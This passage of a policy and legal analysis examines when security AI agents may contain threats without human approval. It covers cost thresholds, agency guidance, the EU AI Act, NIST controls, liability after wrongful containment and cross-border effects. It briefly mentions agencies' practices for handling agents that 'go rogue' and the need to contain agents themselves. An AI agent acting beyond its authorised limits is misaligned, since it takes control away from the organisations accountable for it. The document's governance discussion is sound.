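None of these critics discusses wrongful containment, which could be a larger problem at national scale. Suppose that 10,000 organisations use a domain for ordinary work, and that wrongly blocking it would cost each of them 500. If the domain really is malicious, blocking it at once would save 20 organisations 50,000 each. The cost of a wrong action is then 5 million and the loss averted is 1 million, so the threshold for acting without approval is

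$$\frac{5}{5+1} \approx 83\%$$

For a single organisation that is certain to be a target, the same figures give a threshold of about 1%. A warning that justifies a block on one network may therefore be much too weak to justify a national block. Leaving each owner in control of its own agents would help, but only if the owners don't all accept the same warning automatically.

### Where the official positions really differ

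| Source | What software may do without case-by-case approval | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | High-impact actions |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Narrow, preapproved, reversible actions | High-impact decisions and destructive recovery steps |
| CISA | Not addressed in the alert | Carrying out preapproved containment |
| FBI | Containment under predefined conditions | Actions that could interrupt an essential service |
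| Cyber Shield plan | Eventually, containment and repair | Setting the limits |

Much of the apparent conflict in the guidance disappears when each type of action is considered separately. Isolating an ordinary laptop for two hours is narrow and reversible, so it fits the Australian and FBI advice and arguably the Five Eyes guidance too. None of these agencies recommends letting an agent wipe a server without approval.

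The administrator's account is a point of disagreement. The Five Eyes agencies require prior approval for high-impact actions but don't say whether a decision made a month earlier counts as approval. If it does, their position is close to the FBI's. If a person must approve the particular action, the FBI, which did not co-write the Five Eyes guidance, is recommending something those agencies advise against.

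An organisation could reduce the conflict by letting software take a milder step than disabling the account. For example, if an administrator reports a login prompt that they did not start, the software could end that administrator's sessions and block new sign-ins for two hours, provided at least two other administrators can still sign in. The FBI cites such a report as one sign that could justify immediate action. Anything more drastic would wait for the on-call responder. The software would still be acting without human approval, but a mistake would be unlikely to lock everyone out.

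### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding, but it probably leaves most security software outside its strictest rules. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as water supply, electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure. Under Recital 55, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. A recital guides how courts read the law but does not create duties by itself.

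The exemption depends on what the software is for. An agent that isolates a compromised controller at a water plant could stop the pumps, but its purpose would still be cybersecurity. If the same product also regulated water pressure to prevent accidents, it would no longer be "solely" for cybersecurity. Recital 55 also covers only the Act's critical infrastructure category, so a product that monitors logins and reports on employees' behaviour to their managers could still be high-risk under the Act's employment rules.

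The July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the main duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those in critical infrastructure and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. Even once these duties apply, the Act will not generally require a person to approve each action. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and supervision at L3 could satisfy that requirement.

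Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires senior managers at essential services and many other large organisations to approve and oversee cyber security measures, and allows them to be held liable for failures. A board that chooses automatic containment therefore remains responsible for that decision.

### NIST's controls for agents

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. In August 2025 it proposed separate sets of controls, called overlays, for single agents and for groups of agents. Federal agencies have to select controls from the catalogue, so a finished overlay could carry more weight with them than ordinary advice. Private companies can mostly choose whether to use it, unless a contract requires it.

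The catalogue already includes an optional control that automatically disables a system if a specified security violation is detected. NIST advises organisations to consider whether this would conflict with their need to keep operating. The cost rule involves the same trade-off, which NIST leaves each organisation to resolve.

Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity* reports that NIST also began an initiative in February 2026 on verifying the identity of agents. Identity matters for responsibility because a log that records only "administrator" can't show whether a person or an agent disabled an account. Organisations that let agents isolate machines also need a way to contain those agents. In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for handling agents that go rogue, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*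 (Townsend, 2026).

### Who pays for a wrongful containment

Suppose a company hires a service provider to run a vendor's security software, and the software wrongly disables the company's main server for six hours. Responsibility would depend on the contracts, the local law and the cause of the mistake. The following allocation is a likely starting point, but it is not settled law.

| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the loss |
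|---|---|
| The software followed the company's settings but relied on misleading evidence | The company, unless the vendor had promised better performance |
| The provider let the software do something that the company had reserved for itself | The provider, up to any limit in its contract |
| A faulty update made the software isolate healthy machines | The vendor, up to any limit in its contract |
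| Nobody can establish why the software acted | Usually the company, because it can't prove a claim against anyone else |

In the closest prominent court case, Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the outage that followed the company's faulty July 2024 update. Delta says the outage cost it about $500 million. CrowdStrike has argued that its contract limits its liability to single-digit millions. If that limit held, Delta would bear about 98% or more of its loss, even if CrowdStrike were entirely at fault.

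In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of Delta's claims against CrowdStrike to proceed, including gross negligence and computer trespass. The trespass claim alleges that CrowdStrike changed Delta's machines without permission. A customer who had knowingly left automatic containment on would probably find that argument harder to make. The argument might be stronger if the setting's name had led the customer to expect an approval request, as the names of some of Defender's automation levels could.

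From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product, so people can claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving negligence. The rules don't cover a company's lost business. If software wrongly isolated a hospital system and a patient was harmed, the patient might have a claim under these rules, but the hospital would have to rely on its contract for its own losses.

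Insurance leaves a similar gap. Many cyber policies distinguish between outages caused by an attacker and those caused by a system failure, and some exclude system failures or set a lower limit for them. A wrongful containment involves no successful attack, so it may fall under the system-failure terms. After the CrowdStrike outage, the insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that policies would cover only 10% to 20% of the losses at large US companies. A company should ask its insurer whether its policy covers outages caused by its own security software.

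Official advice on responsibility consists mostly of questions to settle before signing a contract. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors who is accountable when the AI makes an error. The FBI suggests asking a provider which threats it contains on its own, which it only reports, and what it will never do without approval. Written answers would do much to resolve the second case in the table, but they would not raise the limit on what the provider has to pay.

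### Acting outside one's own network

An organisation can authorise software to change its own systems, and can extend that authority to a provider by contract, but it cannot authorise software to enter a stranger's computer. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access without authorisation and has no general exception for victims who retaliate. The UK's Computer Misuse Act similarly prohibits unauthorised access. An agent should therefore have no tools for acting on outside machines.

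Governments have more freedom than companies to let software act. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the White House promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to use agents for both "network defense and disruption", but a national strategy does not give private companies permission to carry out disruption.

Lawful action inside a network can also have effects abroad. If a British firm's software blocks a shared address that a German hospital uses, the hospital may lose a service even though no one entered its systems. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* that international rules rest on the assumption that a person intended each action, and do not settle who is responsible when automated defences in one country affect another. They warn that blocking, rerouting or deception could escalate a conflict automatically.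 That is plausible for a state's defences, but an ordinary company's block is much more likely to cause a commercial dispute than a dispute between states.

*When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Europe paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), shows how hard it can be to trace an agent to a person. It describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million accounts, an average of nearly 90 each. Moltbook is only an analogy, since it was not a defensive system, but a company whose servers receive harmful traffic from an unknown agent would have the same difficulty finding out whom to hold responsible.

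Their paper also identifies dependence on American models as a more immediate cross-border risk for European defenders. When they wrote in July 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which effectively disabled both models for all customers. An organisation that relied on one of them for containment could have suddenly lost that defence. It would have needed another model or staff who could do the work by hand.
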